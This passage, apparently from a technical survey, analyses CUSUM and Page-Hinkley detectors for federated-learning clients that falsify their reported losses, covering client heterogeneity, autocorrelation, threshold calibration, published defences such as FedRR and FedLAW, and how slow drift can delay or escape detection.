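Enough attackers can still shift the median. If 20 out of 100 clients report very high losses, the median rises to 0.32σ above the honest centre. Measured from this median, the attackers' losses look 0.32σ less extreme than they are, and the 80 honest clients' losses look too low. An honest client's ARL0 on the downward sum falls from 338 to about 55. Once half of the clients manipulate their losses together, the median is no longer a reliable measure of honest training.

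### Clients with different data

So far, we have assumed that all honest clients share one loss curve. However, *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente, Soares and Jakovetić, 2025) describes differences between clients' data distributions as a defining characteristic of federated learning. A hospital with difficult cases may have a loss that is always above the median, and a plain residual would make it look manipulated.

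If the gap is constant, the server can estimate it from trusted rounds and subtract it as the client's own offset. But the gap may change during training. Suppose the hospital's loss also starts at 2.3 but levels off at 0.6 instead of 0.3, so its gap to the median grows from 0 to 0.3. A server that estimates the offset from rounds 11 to 30 gets 0.12, and the upward sum passes 4σ around round 50 although the hospital is honest. The hospital's residual drifts upward and then levels off, so no setting of k and h can distinguish the hospital from an attacker who produces the same residuals.

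El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, in *Poison to Detect*, describe a similar ambiguity in the reverse situation, where a dishonest server manipulates a client's model and the resulting change resembles natural variation from differences in clients' data. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all clients draw their data from one distribution, which they call a major limitation of their method.

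In the hospital example, an offset estimated at round 120 would be nearly right, because the gap grows by only another 0.015 after that. However, waiting until then would leave the server unprotected for 120 rounds. A server that has enough clients and knows which ones are similar could instead compare each client with others like it, such as hospitals of the same specialty.

### Missed rounds and old models

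Vicente and colleagues use "cohort" to mean the clients that take part in a given round. They also describe stragglers, which finish late, and stale updates, which start from an outdated global model.

A missed round causes little trouble for CUSUM, because the server can leave the client's sum unchanged and add the next residual when the client returns. It causes more trouble for methods that forecast from the preceding round. *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, introduces FLANDERS, a defence that predicts each client's next model from the one before. If a client was absent from the previous round, FLANDERS has no prediction for it, so it treats the client as a newcomer and compares its model with the current global model.

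Changes in which clients take part matter more. If ten clients take part and their offsets have a standard deviation of 0.20, the median shifts depending on who was picked, which raises the scatter of a residual from 0.10 to about 0.13. The server can avoid most of this increase by subtracting each client's offset before taking the median, and by leaving out clients whose offset it does not yet know.

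Comparing losses across clients is biased when some clients use an older global model. In round 10 of the example, a client still using the model from round 8 has a loss 0.08 higher than the others, which looks like a manipulation of 0.8σ. The server should therefore compare each loss with the median for the same global model, even if the loss arrives two rounds late.

### Scatter that changes

An honest client's losses may vary less as training converges. Suppose their standard deviation σ falls from 0.10 to 0.02 while the server keeps its original settings, k = 0.05 and h = 0.40. A client can now add 0.05 to every loss, 2.5 times the current σ, without making the CUSUM sum tend to rise. By Siegmund's formula, the alarm then takes about 450 rounds on average.

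If the server underestimates σ, it gets more false alarms. When the true σ is 20% higher than the assumed value, ARL0 falls from 338 to about 109.

The server can estimate the current σ from the spread of the clients' residuals in a round. A suitable measure is the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the residuals from their own median), multiplied by 1.483 to match the standard deviation of a normal distribution. Like the median, it is robust to a minority of extreme values. With ten clients, its standard error is more than a third of σ, so the server should average it over several rounds. The server also needs a separate scale for each client, because a loss averaged over 50 examples varies about twice as much as one averaged over 200.

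Rescaling does not make the residuals normal. A loss cannot fall below zero, but a few hard examples can make it very high. The software company SigmaXL simulated a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and found that its ARL0 dropped from 370 for normal data to about 161 for strongly skewed data.

### Dependence between rounds

Autocorrelation means that a value in a series is correlated with earlier values of the same series. The simplest model is the first-order autoregressive process, AR(1):

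x_t − μ = φ(x_(t−1) − μ) + a_t

Here μ is the mean, a_t is fresh noise and φ is the correlation between neighbouring rounds. With φ = 0.5, a loss 0.10 above the mean is followed, on average, by a loss 0.05 above it and then one 0.025 above it.

A positive φ shortens ARL0 because high losses come in runs, and CUSUM is designed to react to runs of high losses. Over many rounds, the variance of the summed losses grows by

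σ²(1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …) = σ²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

per round. For φ = 0.5 this is 3σ², so the sum wanders as if the standard deviation were 1.73σ. Measured in that larger unit, k shrinks from 0.5 to 0.29 and h from 4 to 2.31, and Siegmund's formula then gives an ARL0 of about 27 instead of 338. Weak correlation does damage too, with an ARL0 of about 172 at φ = 0.1 and 98 at φ = 0.2.

These figures are rough because the formula assumes independent rounds, but the direction of the effect is well established. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) derives a closed-form approximation for a variant of CUSUM, confirms it by simulation, and finds that ARL0 falls as positive correlation rises.

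An operator would have to measure how strongly honest losses depend on each other. Gabrielli and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this dependence. They followed an honest and a malicious client through 50 rounds of training on handwritten digits and found that each honest model shared more information with the next one than each malicious model did. However, they measured model parameters, which give little indication of the size of φ for losses. Subtracting the median removes dependence that all clients share, such as the after-effects of a poor global model, but leaves dependence from a client's own data.

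*Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes two usual remedies for autocorrelation. One is to forecast each value from the previous ones and monitor the forecast errors, which are independent if the forecasting model is right. The other is to monitor the original series with limits that allow for the correlation.

The drawback of forecast errors is that the forecast adapts to the manipulation. With a baseline of 0.50 and a φ of 0.5, a loss that jumps to 0.70 and stays there produces an error of 0.20 in the first manipulated round, when the forecast is still 0.50. The forecast then rises to 0.60, and the error is 0.10 from then on. Larsen and colleagues show that, in general, the first error contains the whole jump and each later error contains only a constant fraction of it, which is 1 − φ for an AR(1) process. Under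 a slow drift, the error likewise grows at only 1 − φ times the drift rate.

Tyagi and Yadav (2024), in *Combined Quality Control Scheme for Monitoring Autocorrelated Process*, simulated this drawback by running a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 on forecast errors, keeping ARL0 near 370. They shifted the original series by one standard deviation of the forecast errors.

| φ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
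|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay in rounds | 9.9 | 16.2 | 35.3 | 120.6 | 284.3 |

Adjusting the limits delays detection about as much in the running example. At φ = 0.5, restoring an ARL0 of 338 requires a threshold of about 10.3σ, which raises the delay for a 1σ jump from 8 rounds to about 19. Monitoring forecast errors with the original k and h would take about 21 rounds. For simpler charts that test each observation separately, Wieringa (1998) found that adjusted limits work better when the correlation is positive and forecast errors work better when it is negative. Adjusted limits are also easier to operate because the server does not have to fit a forecasting model for each client.

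A third option is to use losses from fewer rounds. In an AR(1) process, the correlation between losses j rounds apart is φ^j, so if φ is 0.5, consecutive losses from a phone that joins every tenth round have a correlation of about 0.001. Autocorrelation is therefore mainly a problem for hospitals and other clients that take part in every round. Discarding some of their rounds would reduce the autocorrelation, but Tyagi and Yadav point out that it would also give the detector less information.

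Averaging consecutive rounds is safe only if the server allows for the correlation between the rounds in each average. King (2008), in *Monitoring the Process Mean of Autocorrelated Data*, simulated a chart of data with a φ of 0.65, using limits that would give one false alarm every 100 averages if all values were independent. False alarms came every 28 averages when each average covered two values, and every 6 when each covered ten.

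### Too few clean rounds

The server estimates each client's offset from a limited number of rounds, and any error stays in the residuals as a permanent shift. The mean of n independent rounds has a standard error of σ/√n. The next table gives ARL0 for the upward sum when the estimate is wrong by exactly that much, with k = 0.5 and h = 4:

| Clean rounds | Standard error | ARL0, offset too low | ARL0, offset too high |
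|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22σ | 89 | 1,680 |
| 50 | 0.14σ | 140 | 909 |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 179 | 674 |

Even after 100 clean rounds, an unlucky client can have false alarms almost twice as often as intended. After 20 clean rounds, the false-alarm rates of two honest clients can differ by a factor of nearly 20. An offset that is too high also delays the detection of an attacker. With 20 clean rounds, a 1σ jump takes 12 or 13 rounds to detect instead of 8.

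Autocorrelation makes the estimate less precise. King gives a formula for the variance of a correlated mean, and with a φ of 0.5 the standard error over 20 rounds grows from 0.22σ to 0.37σ, about the same as for seven independent rounds. If a phone takes part in only 20 rounds altogether, using them all for the estimate leaves none to monitor. For such clients the server may do better to use the average offset of similar clients, or no offset.

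An attacker may also be present during the supposedly clean rounds. If a client adds 0.20 to its reported loss from the first round onward, its offset is 0.20 too high and its residuals look normal. If it later stops, the downward sum would register a 2σ drop. If it cheats in only five of the 20 rounds, its mean offset rises by 0.05, and the same manipulation later appears as 1.5σ instead of 2σ.

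Xie and colleagues assume that no attack happens during the start-up period, which lasts 50 rounds in their experiments. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that FLANDERS may miss a client that is malicious from the beginning, and recommend using an outlier-resistant aggregation rule in the first round. They also replace any update that FLANDERS has flagged before they refit its forecasting model. Otherwise, a poisoned update would make the next poisoned one look normal and a return to honest behaviour look suspicious. A loss monitor can likewise stop updating a client's offset once that client's sum begins to rise.

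None of this identifies an attacker who has cheated from the start. If all clients had similar data, the server could set every offset to zero, and an extra 0.20 would stand out. But when honest clients' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.20, an offset of 0.20 is ordinary. A server that allows for differences between clients will therefore necessarily miss some early manipulation.

### The series to monitor

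These corrections lead to the following procedure:

1. Record the same kind of loss for every client, along with the version of the global model it refers to.
2. In rounds that the operator trusts, preferably after the steepest part of the fall, estimate each client's offset aᵢ from the median and its scatter cᵢ relative to that of a typical client.
3. For each global model, subtract the offsets from the losses. Take the median m_t of the results and their spread s_t, averaged over recent rounds.
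4. Calculate the residual zᵢ,t = (xᵢ,t − aᵢ − m_t)/(cᵢ s_t), where xᵢ,t is the client's loss.
5. Run an upward and a downward CUSUM on the residuals. Keep aᵢ and cᵢ fixed, and leave the sums unchanged when the client is absent.
6. Choose the threshold by running the detector on honest loss histories, which include whatever autocorrelation and skew remain.

The last step needs a lot of data. The standard deviation of the time to a false alarm is about equal to its mean, so 100 observed false alarms determine ARL0 to within about 10%. Observing that many takes about 34,000 honest losses for an ARL0 of 338, or 338 rounds with 100 clients, and ten million losses for the ARL0 of 100,000 that a server would want before expelling clients. Larsen and colleagues needed 21,512 simulated runs to determine an ARL0 of 370 to within 5 rounds. A federated server will usually have to simulate too, using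 a model fitted to its honest residuals, but that model may be inaccurate for the extreme losses that rare false alarms depend on.

The procedure still assumes that an honest client's gap to the median stays constant after the trusted rounds. An honest hospital violates this assumption when it buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. The server must also have enough clients for a stable median, and only a small minority of them can be manipulators. The honest histories used to set the threshold must resemble those of later training runs.

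## What federated-learning experiments have shown

No published experiment appears to run CUSUM or Page-Hinkley on the loss histories of individual clients. The closest experiments either monitor losses but test each round separately, or accumulate evidence across rounds but take it from the model's parameters.

### A rule for sudden changes in the reported loss

Bhaskar and colleagues call their defence FL-LTD. The server stores each client's reported losses and computes the relative change from one round to the next:

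Δ_t = |ℓ_t − ℓ_(t−1)| / (ℓ_(t−1) + ε)

Here ℓ_t is the client's loss in round t, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags the client if Δ_t exceeds an upper threshold, since a sudden change may mean the loss was manipulated. It also flags the client if Δ_t is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, because a client whose loss hardly moves may not be training.

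A flagged client stays in the federation, but its updates count for less for a fixed number of rounds. If the server has five equally weighted clients and cuts one client's weight to a tenth of the others', that client's share of the average falls from 20% to 2.4%. A new flag restarts the penalty. This should work well against on-off manipulation, because the loss changes abruptly each time the attacker starts or stops cheating.

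The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images. Five clients with different mixes of digits trained for 20 rounds. One of them began manipulating its reported loss after an honest warm-up. Final test accuracy was 0.84 with FL-LTD and 0.41 with plain federated averaging.

The cause of this difference is unclear. Plain federated averaging ignores the reported loss, so a false report alone cannot have lowered its accuracy. Bhaskar and colleagues write that the attack does not directly modify gradients, but their threat model also allows a client to manipulate its training. If the malicious client also sent corrupted updates, that would explain both the damage and the benefit of reducing its weight. If its updates were uncorrupted, FL-LTD was only discarding useful data. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report a run without an attacker, which would have helped settle this.

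They also give no threshold values and no false-alarm rate. Four honest clients over 20 rounds produce only 76 loss changes. Even if none of these had triggered a false alarm, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that ARL0, the average time to a false alarm, is longer than about 26 rounds per client.

In the running example, where the baseline is 0.50 and σ is 0.10, the server would have to set the rule's upper threshold at 1.47 to flag an honest client for a sudden change only once in about 340 rounds. A loss would then have to rise by 147% in one round to count as suspicious. A 2σ jump, from 0.50 to 0.70, would have about a 2% chance of triggering the rule. If the client then stayed at 0.70, the rule would be even less likely to flag it than an honest client, because the same scatter is a smaller fraction of a higher loss. A CUSUM with the same ARL0 detects the jump to 0.70 in about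 three rounds.

The rule can detect smaller jumps when losses scatter less. If σ were 5% of the loss, the threshold could be a 22% change, but a jump would still have to be 4.4σ to have an even chance of detection. A slow drift of 0.01 per round changes a loss of 0.50 by only 2%, far below even this threshold.

The lower threshold can also cause false alarms. Halfway through training, when the loss is around 1.00, two consecutive honest losses with a σ of 0.10 differ by less than 1% in about one round out of 18. If the server treated such a small change as stagnation, it would penalise one of five honest clients about every four rounds.

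### Detectors for honest change

Other federated systems monitor losses or prediction errors to detect concept drift, a lasting change in the data that makes a trained model less accurate. In *Asynchronous Federated Learning for Sensor Data with Concept Drift* (2021), each client evaluates the model on new samples before training on them. A statistical test then compares the latest result with the mean of all earlier ones. This mean resembles Page-Hinkley's baseline, but unlike Page-Hinkley, the test does not add up deviations over time.

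*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) sets each client's threshold at the median of its past errors plus 1.4826 times their median absolute deviation. For normally distributed errors, this threshold is one standard deviation above the median, and about 16% of honest errors exceed it. That may be acceptable if an alarm only causes the client to adapt its model. If a server penalised clients at the same threshold, it would penalise each honest client about once every six rounds.

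A client can also check the server by monitoring its own loss. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) studies attacks in which a dishonest server sends clients a manipulated model to reconstruct their private data. The model's accuracy on the client's data collapses, so the client can look for the disruption in its local loss. This is an easy case for a loss monitor because the change is large and abrupt and the attacker does not report the loss.

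Honest drift can cause false alarms at the server. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, Alhelou, Singh and Wang address drift and attacks together for intrusion detection in industrial networks, but their attackers send poisoned model updates rather than false losses.

### CUSUM on ranks

The closest use of CUSUM is FedRR, a method by Xie and colleagues that monitors clients' updates. To learn what honest updates look like, the server collects updates from five clients during 50 rounds without attacks. Each update is a list of 4.3 million numbers, and the server finds a small set of directions that accounts for most of the variation among them. From round 51 onward, it measures the length of the part of each new update that lies outside these directions. This length should be unusually large if the update comes from corrupted data or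 has been altered.

The server does not know how long an honest remainder should be, because it depends on the model and the stage of training. It therefore only ranks the clients by length, from 1 for the shortest remainder to K for the longest, where K is the number of clients. It then turns each rank R into a score:

z = Φ⁻¹((R − U)/K)

U is a random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With five clients, rank 5 makes (R − U)/K a random number between 0.8 and 1, so the score is always above 0.84 and averages 1.40. The average score is 0 for rank 3 and −1.40 for rank 1. If a client is equally likely to have any rank, its scores follow a standard normal distribution exactly. The server runs an upward CUSUM on each client's scores, raises an alarm when the largest sum passes the threshold, and attributes the alarm to the client with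 that sum.

Xie and colleagues prove that the ranks behave this way when all clients are honest and draw independent data from the same distribution. All clients start the round from the same global model, so whose remainder is longest depends only on chance, and each of the 120 possible orders of five clients is equally likely. The orders are also independent from round to round, because the server averages the updates without regard to who sent them, so the next model carries no information about the clients' order, and the clients then train on new data.

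Before training starts, the server knows how the ranks of honest losses are distributed, so it can find the threshold for any ARL0 by simulating random orders, without any honest training runs. For a CUSUM on the losses themselves, the server would need thousands of honest losses to choose its threshold by trial.

In the experiments, five clients with similar data trained a network on MNIST, and one of them began to attack in round 51. The control method ran the same rank-based CUSUM on the total length of each update instead of the remainder. The ranges in the table cover three settings of the allowance:

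| Attack | Delay with FedRR (rounds) | Delay with update length (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| False labels on 1 in 250 examples | 4.4–4.8 | 7.9–8.1 |
| Noise added to the images | 4.6–5.1 | 8.1–8.4 |
| Noise added to the parameters | 4.1–4.4 | 21.1–22.3 |

The short delays came with frequent false alarms. Xie and colleagues set ARL0 to 30 rounds for the five clients together, or about 150 rounds per client, because a longer experiment would have taken too much training time. The control method took 21 to 22 rounds to flag noisy parameters, which hardly counts as detection when false alarms are expected every 30 rounds on average. Xie and colleagues report how long the alarm took but not how often the server identified the right client.

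FedRR's delays would grow with a stricter threshold, and the increase can be estimated. The estimates here use an allowance of d. The paper's formula subtracts d/2, but its thresholds match an ARL0 of 30 only if the allowance is d. With d/2, Siegmund's formula gives an ARL0 nearer 10. For d = 0.5, the threshold is 3.28. An attacker that ranks first in every round raises its statistic by an average of 1.40 − 0.50 = 0.90 per round and passes the threshold after about 4.3 rounds, allowing for overshoot. The measured delay for noisy parameters was 4.33 rounds, so the noisy-parameter attacker must have ranked first almost every time.

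With five clients, no attack can be detected much faster at this setting, because ranks do not reflect how far ahead the first client is. At a threshold of 9.65, which gives each client an ARL0 of about 100,000 rounds, even the crudest attack would take about 11 rounds to detect. Detection is faster in larger federations, because ranking first among 100 clients is stronger evidence than ranking first among five. First place among 100 scores 2.67 on average, which reduces the minimum delay at the 9.65 threshold to about five rounds.

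When several clients attack, they lower each other's ranks. If two of five clients always share the top two places, each gains only 0.47 per round on average and needs about eight rounds to reach 3.28.

### Ranking losses instead of updates

The proof does not depend on what the server ranks, so it would also apply to training losses if the clients compute them in the same way from the same global model and their data are alike. A server could rank each round's losses and run CUSUM on the resulting scores, although Xie and colleagues did not try this.

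Ranking the clients' losses would avoid several problems with raw losses. If all losses fall as the model learns, their order stays random. Shrinking scatter and a skewed distribution also don't matter, as long as they affect all clients equally. For example, five clients with losses of 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.95 and 1.07 get ranks 1 to 5. If the last client reported 10 instead of 1.07, it would still have rank 5 and the same average score of 1.40. To catch clients that report low losses, the server could run a second sum with the signs reversed.

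The weak point is that clients must have similar data. Suppose one honest hospital has difficult cases and ranks first in 40% of rounds instead of 20%, with the other four ranks equally likely. Its average score rises from 0 to 0.35. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 3.28, its ARL0 falls from about 160 rounds to about 30. The server could first subtract each client's usual offset from its loss, but any error in the offsets would affect the ranks, so the guarantee would only be approximate.

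Parsa and colleagues measured how far honest clients' expected losses lay from the overall average and found very small differences, even when the data were extremely uneven. They made the data uneven by giving each client mostly one class of image, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals with older equipment or more difficult patients. Even a small difference can distort the ranks if σ is also small.

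The proof also requires new, independent data in every round. A client that trains on the same records each time may keep a similar rank for many rounds, which would shorten ARL0, as autocorrelation in the losses does. Xie and colleagues leave correlated data for future work. They also suggest treating a client's rank as missing data when the client misses a round, which would require a modified detector.

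### A sequential test on the average model

Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested a relative of CUSUM that monitors the model parameters averaged over all clients. In their setting there is no central server that combines the updates. Each client trains for a number of steps and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. The test statistic at step t is

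R_t = max over s ≤ t of s × |Ȳ_s − Ȳ_t|

where Ȳ_s is the mean of the averaged parameters over the first s steps. For a single parameter with the values 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the mean of all five is 1.4. The mean of the first three is 1, which gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, the largest value for any s. The maximum at s = 3 correctly indicates that the change came after the third value.

Like Page-Hinkley, this test takes its baseline from the monitored series, but it has no allowance, and its threshold controls the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. The operator simulates the random fluctuations of honest training many times and chooses the threshold that makes this chance about 5%. For a run of 500 steps, this corresponds to an ARL0 of about 10,000 steps.

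In simulations, ten clients learned a linear model with two coefficients and averaged their parameters every 20 steps. At step 250, the correct coefficients of half of the clients shifted by a fixed amount. The stopping step is the average over the runs in which the test raised an alarm:

| Shift | Runs with an alarm | Average stopping step | Steps since the attack began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 4.6% | – | – |
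| 0.5 | 17.2% | 401 | 151 |
| 1 | 96.6% | 412 | 162 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 390 | 140 |
| 2 | 100% | 356 | 106 |
| 3 | 100% | 335 | 85 |

The shifts are in units of the coefficients, so a shift of 1 is not the 1σ shift of the earlier calculations. The false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%. Halving the shift from 1 to 0.5 reduced detection from nearly every run to about one in six, because most runs ended before enough evidence had accumulated. The average of 401 for the smallest shift is misleadingly early because it leaves out the many runs without an alarm and includes some false alarms from before the attack.

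Even large shifts took many steps to detect. Tripling the shift from 1 to 3 only about halved the delay, probably because the averaged parameters approach their new values gradually. However, a delay of 162 steps is only about eight exchanges between clients. The test also estimated when the attack began. For a shift of 2, the average estimate was the correct step, 250, but individual estimates ranged from about 119 to 287.

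A second experiment used MNIST, a simple linear classifier and five clients. At step 50 of 200, three clients began to swap the labels of certain digits, such as 1 and 7. The test detected the attack in 90% of runs, on average about 46 steps after it began, and raised a false alarm in 6% of runs without an attack. It worked even though most clients were malicious, which makes comparing each client with the median fail.

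However, the test cannot identify the attackers, because it monitors only the average. It also needs estimates of how honest training fluctuates, which Bonnerjee and colleagues obtained from a warm-up phase. As in the FedRR experiments, every attack began at full strength, so the results do not show how either method would handle slow drift.

### Ordinary losses, harmful updates

FedRR and the sequential test can react to a corrupted update even if the client's reported loss looks normal. Parsa and colleagues show what can happen when a defence relies on losses alone. They compared their method, FedLAW, with a loss-only variant. In both versions, the server makes a tentative model θ̃ from the clients' updates, sends it back and asks each client i for its loss fᵢ(θ̃). The loss-only variant then chooses the clients' weights wᵢ to minimise

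Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ̃)

subject to a cap on each weight and a limit on how many clients can have any weight at all. With ten clients and a cap of one sixth, the variant in effect keeps the six clients with the lowest losses and weights them equally.

FedLAW asks instead what losses would result if the server used the new weights to build the model. It minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ − αGw)

where θ is the current model, G contains the clients' gradients, w is the list of weights and α is the step size. A group of clients gets a good score only if its combined update lowers the group's own losses. A client that sends a reversed gradient spoils the update for the rest, so the method has a reason to exclude it even if it reports a normal loss.

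They tested both versions on MNIST with ten clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. When the attackers reversed their gradients but reported ordinary losses, both versions eventually reduced the attackers' weights to nearly zero. The loss-only version took longer, learned more slowly and ended with a less accurate model. Under label flipping, which raises the attackers' own losses, the two versions performed more alike. The results appear only as curves, so there is no exact delay to compare with the CUSUM calculations.

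The loss-only variant probably excluded these attackers because a reversed gradient pushes the shared model towards a higher loss on the attacker's own data, so even truthfully reported losses eventually rise enough to be detected. If the attacker instead invented ordinary losses, CUSUM would have nothing to detect.

The reversed gradients in these experiments did substantial harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, FedLAW reached 59.4% accuracy and the best competing defence 56.2%, while some other defences failed to converge. A subtler attack, which keeps malicious updates close to the honest average, did much less damage, and even plain averaging performed fairly well against it. Overall accuracy does not measure every kind of harm, though, and a backdoor can leave it almost unchanged.

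A server that can see individual updates can add up evidence from them over time. In *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022) keep two records for each client: the average of its gradients over the last few rounds and the sum of all its gradients so far. The average smooths out the randomness of single rounds, and the sum captures the client's total influence on the model. On two datasets, their method withstood up to 47.5% malicious clients while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

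Their method assumes that attackers cheat in every round. Unlike CUSUM, the long sum never resets to zero, so a client that began attacking after 100 honest rounds would still have the gradients from those rounds counted in its favour. Gupta and colleagues also found that honest clients with poor data, such as blurred images, can look much like attackers that add noise to their updates. Their server gives such clients a lower weight instead of removing them, because they may have examples that no other client has.

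## Why slow drift escapes some detectors and only delays others

The experiments with FedRR and the average model did not test slow drift. Whether a detector that adds up deviations catches a drift of ρ per round depends mainly on its baseline. With a fixed baseline, the deviations include the whole drift, but a baseline that adjusts to recent losses may rise as fast as the drift.

The numbers below are calculated, not measured, except where a source is named. Each calculation is for a series with no random scatter or training trend, followed by a discussion of how scatter changes the result. As before, k and δ are 0.5σ, and h and λ are 4σ.

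### A fixed baseline

After j rounds of drift, the loss is ρj above the baseline. CUSUM subtracts k from every deviation, so the sum stays at zero for the first k/ρ rounds. After that it grows by ρ, then 2ρ, then 3ρ and so on, which adds up to about ρm²/2 after m more rounds. This reaches h when m = √(2h/ρ), so

delay ≈ k/ρ + √(2h/ρ)

For a drift of 0.01σ per round, the delay is 50 + 28 = 78 rounds. In the running example (baseline 0.50, σ = 0.10), the loss has risen to 0.578 by then. The delay is 14 rounds at 0.1σ per round and 589 rounds at 0.001σ.

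A drift that never stops will eventually exceed any allowance, but training may end first. In a run of 200 rounds, a drift slower than about 0.0033σ per round causes no alarm, and by the last round it has raised the loss by up to 0.66σ.

Random scatter makes the alarm come sooner, because a chance run of high losses can push the sum over the threshold before the drift alone would. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, lists average delays that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009 for k = 0.5σ and h = 5.62σ, where ARL0 is about 1,730 rounds:

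| Drift per round | Delay without scatter (formula) | Average delay with scatter (published) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 16 | 14.7 |
| 0.05σ | 25 | 21.6 |
| 0.01σ | 83 | 61.8 |
| 0.005σ | 147 | 98.6 |
| 0.001σ | 606 | 275 |
| 0.0005σ | 1,150 | 412 |

Scatter barely changes the delay for fast drift but cuts it by more than half for the slowest drift. For h = 4σ and a drift of 0.01σ per round, treating the drift as a slowly rising shift and using Siegmund's formula for the alarm rate at each level gives an estimated delay of about 48 rounds, compared with 78 without scatter. The same method gives 62 rounds for a case where the published delay is 61.8. The published values also show that a lower allowance shortens the delay for slow drift. With k = 0.25σ and the same ARL0, the delay at 0.001σ per round falls from 275 rounds to 231.

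The server gets this help only if the manipulated losses still scatter. A client that invents its reported loss can send a perfectly smooth series, and the longer delays then apply. It cannot do this when the server measures the loss.

A stricter threshold costs little against endless drift. Raising h from 4σ to 9.65σ, which increases ARL0 from 338 rounds to about 100,000, lengthens the delay without scatter from 78 rounds to 94. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, explain why in general terms. They extended Lorden's law to changes that keep growing, and proved that when false alarms are very rare, even the best detector must wait until the expected evidence adds up to about log γ. For a drift in normal losses, round j contributes (ρj)²/2, and n rounds contribute about ρ²n³/6. The wait is therefore about

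(6 log γ / ρ²)^(1/3)

Under slow drift, the detection delay grows with the cube root of log γ, whereas after a lasting jump it grows in proportion to log γ. Like Lorden's law, the cube-root rule is only a rough guide at realistic values of γ.

If the drift levels off at or below k and there is no scatter, the sum never leaves zero. With scatter, the plateau behaves like a small lasting shift. At a plateau of 0.1σ, the average time to an alarm is about 179 rounds, roughly half that for an honest client. At 0.3σ, it is 60 rounds, but the stricter threshold of 9.65σ raises this to about 880, far longer than a typical training run.

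### An experiment with gradual drift

Hong (2026, *The Boiling Frog Threshold*) measured how slow a drift has to be to escape detectors with a fixed baseline. The experiments used simulated walking robots whose sensor readings gradually went wrong. A separate model predicted each robot's next readings, and the detectors monitored the model's prediction error. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The drift began at step 300, and the detectors took their baseline from the steps before it.

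As the drift rate increased, the share of episodes with an alarm rose abruptly from almost none to almost all. The threshold depended on the detector. For one robot and one family of detectors, stricter settings raised it from a drift rate of about 0.0003 to about 0.004. Hong interprets the threshold as the point below which the system absorbs drift as normal variation. Episode length may also be part of the explanation, because a linear drift has at most 700 steps to grow, and a slower drift might have become visible in longer episodes.

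The study also shows that a late alarm can be useless. At one of the drift rates tested, a one-legged robot fell about 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had raised an alarm. The robot often fell even with almost no drift, but the drift made it fall sooner. In federated learning, the equivalent question is how much damage a client can do in the 78 rounds before the alarm.

### Page-Hinkley's running mean

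Suppose that a client's loss drifts upward from its very first round. After t rounds the loss has risen by ρt, but the mean of all losses so far has risen by only about half as much. The gap between them, ρt/2, therefore keeps growing. It passes δ after 2δ/ρ rounds, and the sum then needs another 2√(λ/ρ) rounds to reach the threshold:

delay ≈ 2δ/ρ + 2√(λ/ρ)

For a drift of 0.01σ per round, this gives 100 + 40 = 140 rounds. That is the worst case, because any honest rounds before the drift keep the running mean lower. After 100 honest rounds the delay is about 96 rounds, and after a very long honest history it approaches the 78 rounds needed with a fixed baseline. The running mean therefore delays detection of steady drift but does not prevent it.

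The implementation can add a little to the delay. Menelaus multiplies its threshold by the running mean, so an upward drift raises both the baseline and the threshold. If the operator sets the threshold to equal 4σ at a loss of 0.50, the delay grows from 140 rounds to about 143.

A jump after a short honest history can escape, as shown earlier, and its largest size can be calculated. If the loss jumps by d after n honest rounds, then t rounds later the gap has shrunk to

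d × n/(n + t)

The sum grows only while this gap is larger than δ. Adding up the excess over those rounds gives a peak of at most

n(d ln(d/δ) − d + δ)

For a 1σ jump after 20 honest rounds, the formula gives 3.9σ, just below the threshold of 4σ. Adding up the rounds one by one gives a peak of 3.6σ. If the mean leaves out the loss under test, as Franck and colleagues prefer, the peak is 4.1σ, which triggers the alarm. The earlier a jump happens, the larger it can be without triggering the alarm. By the formula, a 1.25σ jump stays below the threshold after 10 honest rounds, while the limit after 100 is about 0.71σ.

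With random variation in the losses, many of these jumps would still cause an alarm. The sum of 20 losses has a standard deviation of about 4.5σ, so random variation can easily make up a shortfall of 0.4σ. But this has to happen while the gap is still wide. In later rounds the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t and the evidence per round in proportion to 1/t², so the total evidence has a finite limit. Liang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the evidence grows without limit, so it does not guarantee that a server will ever detect such a jump.

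An attacker can also combine the two approaches by drifting more and more slowly. Suppose it always keeps its loss exactly δ above the running mean. Without scatter the sum never grows, and after t rounds the loss exceeds its honest level by

δ × (1 + ln((n + t)/n))

With 20 honest rounds at the start, an attacker can raise the loss by 1.7σ after 200 rounds of manipulation and 2.5σ after 1,000 without triggering Page-Hinkley, but raising it by 5σ would take about 162,000 rounds. The test therefore allows a moderate manipulation but makes a large one impractically slow.

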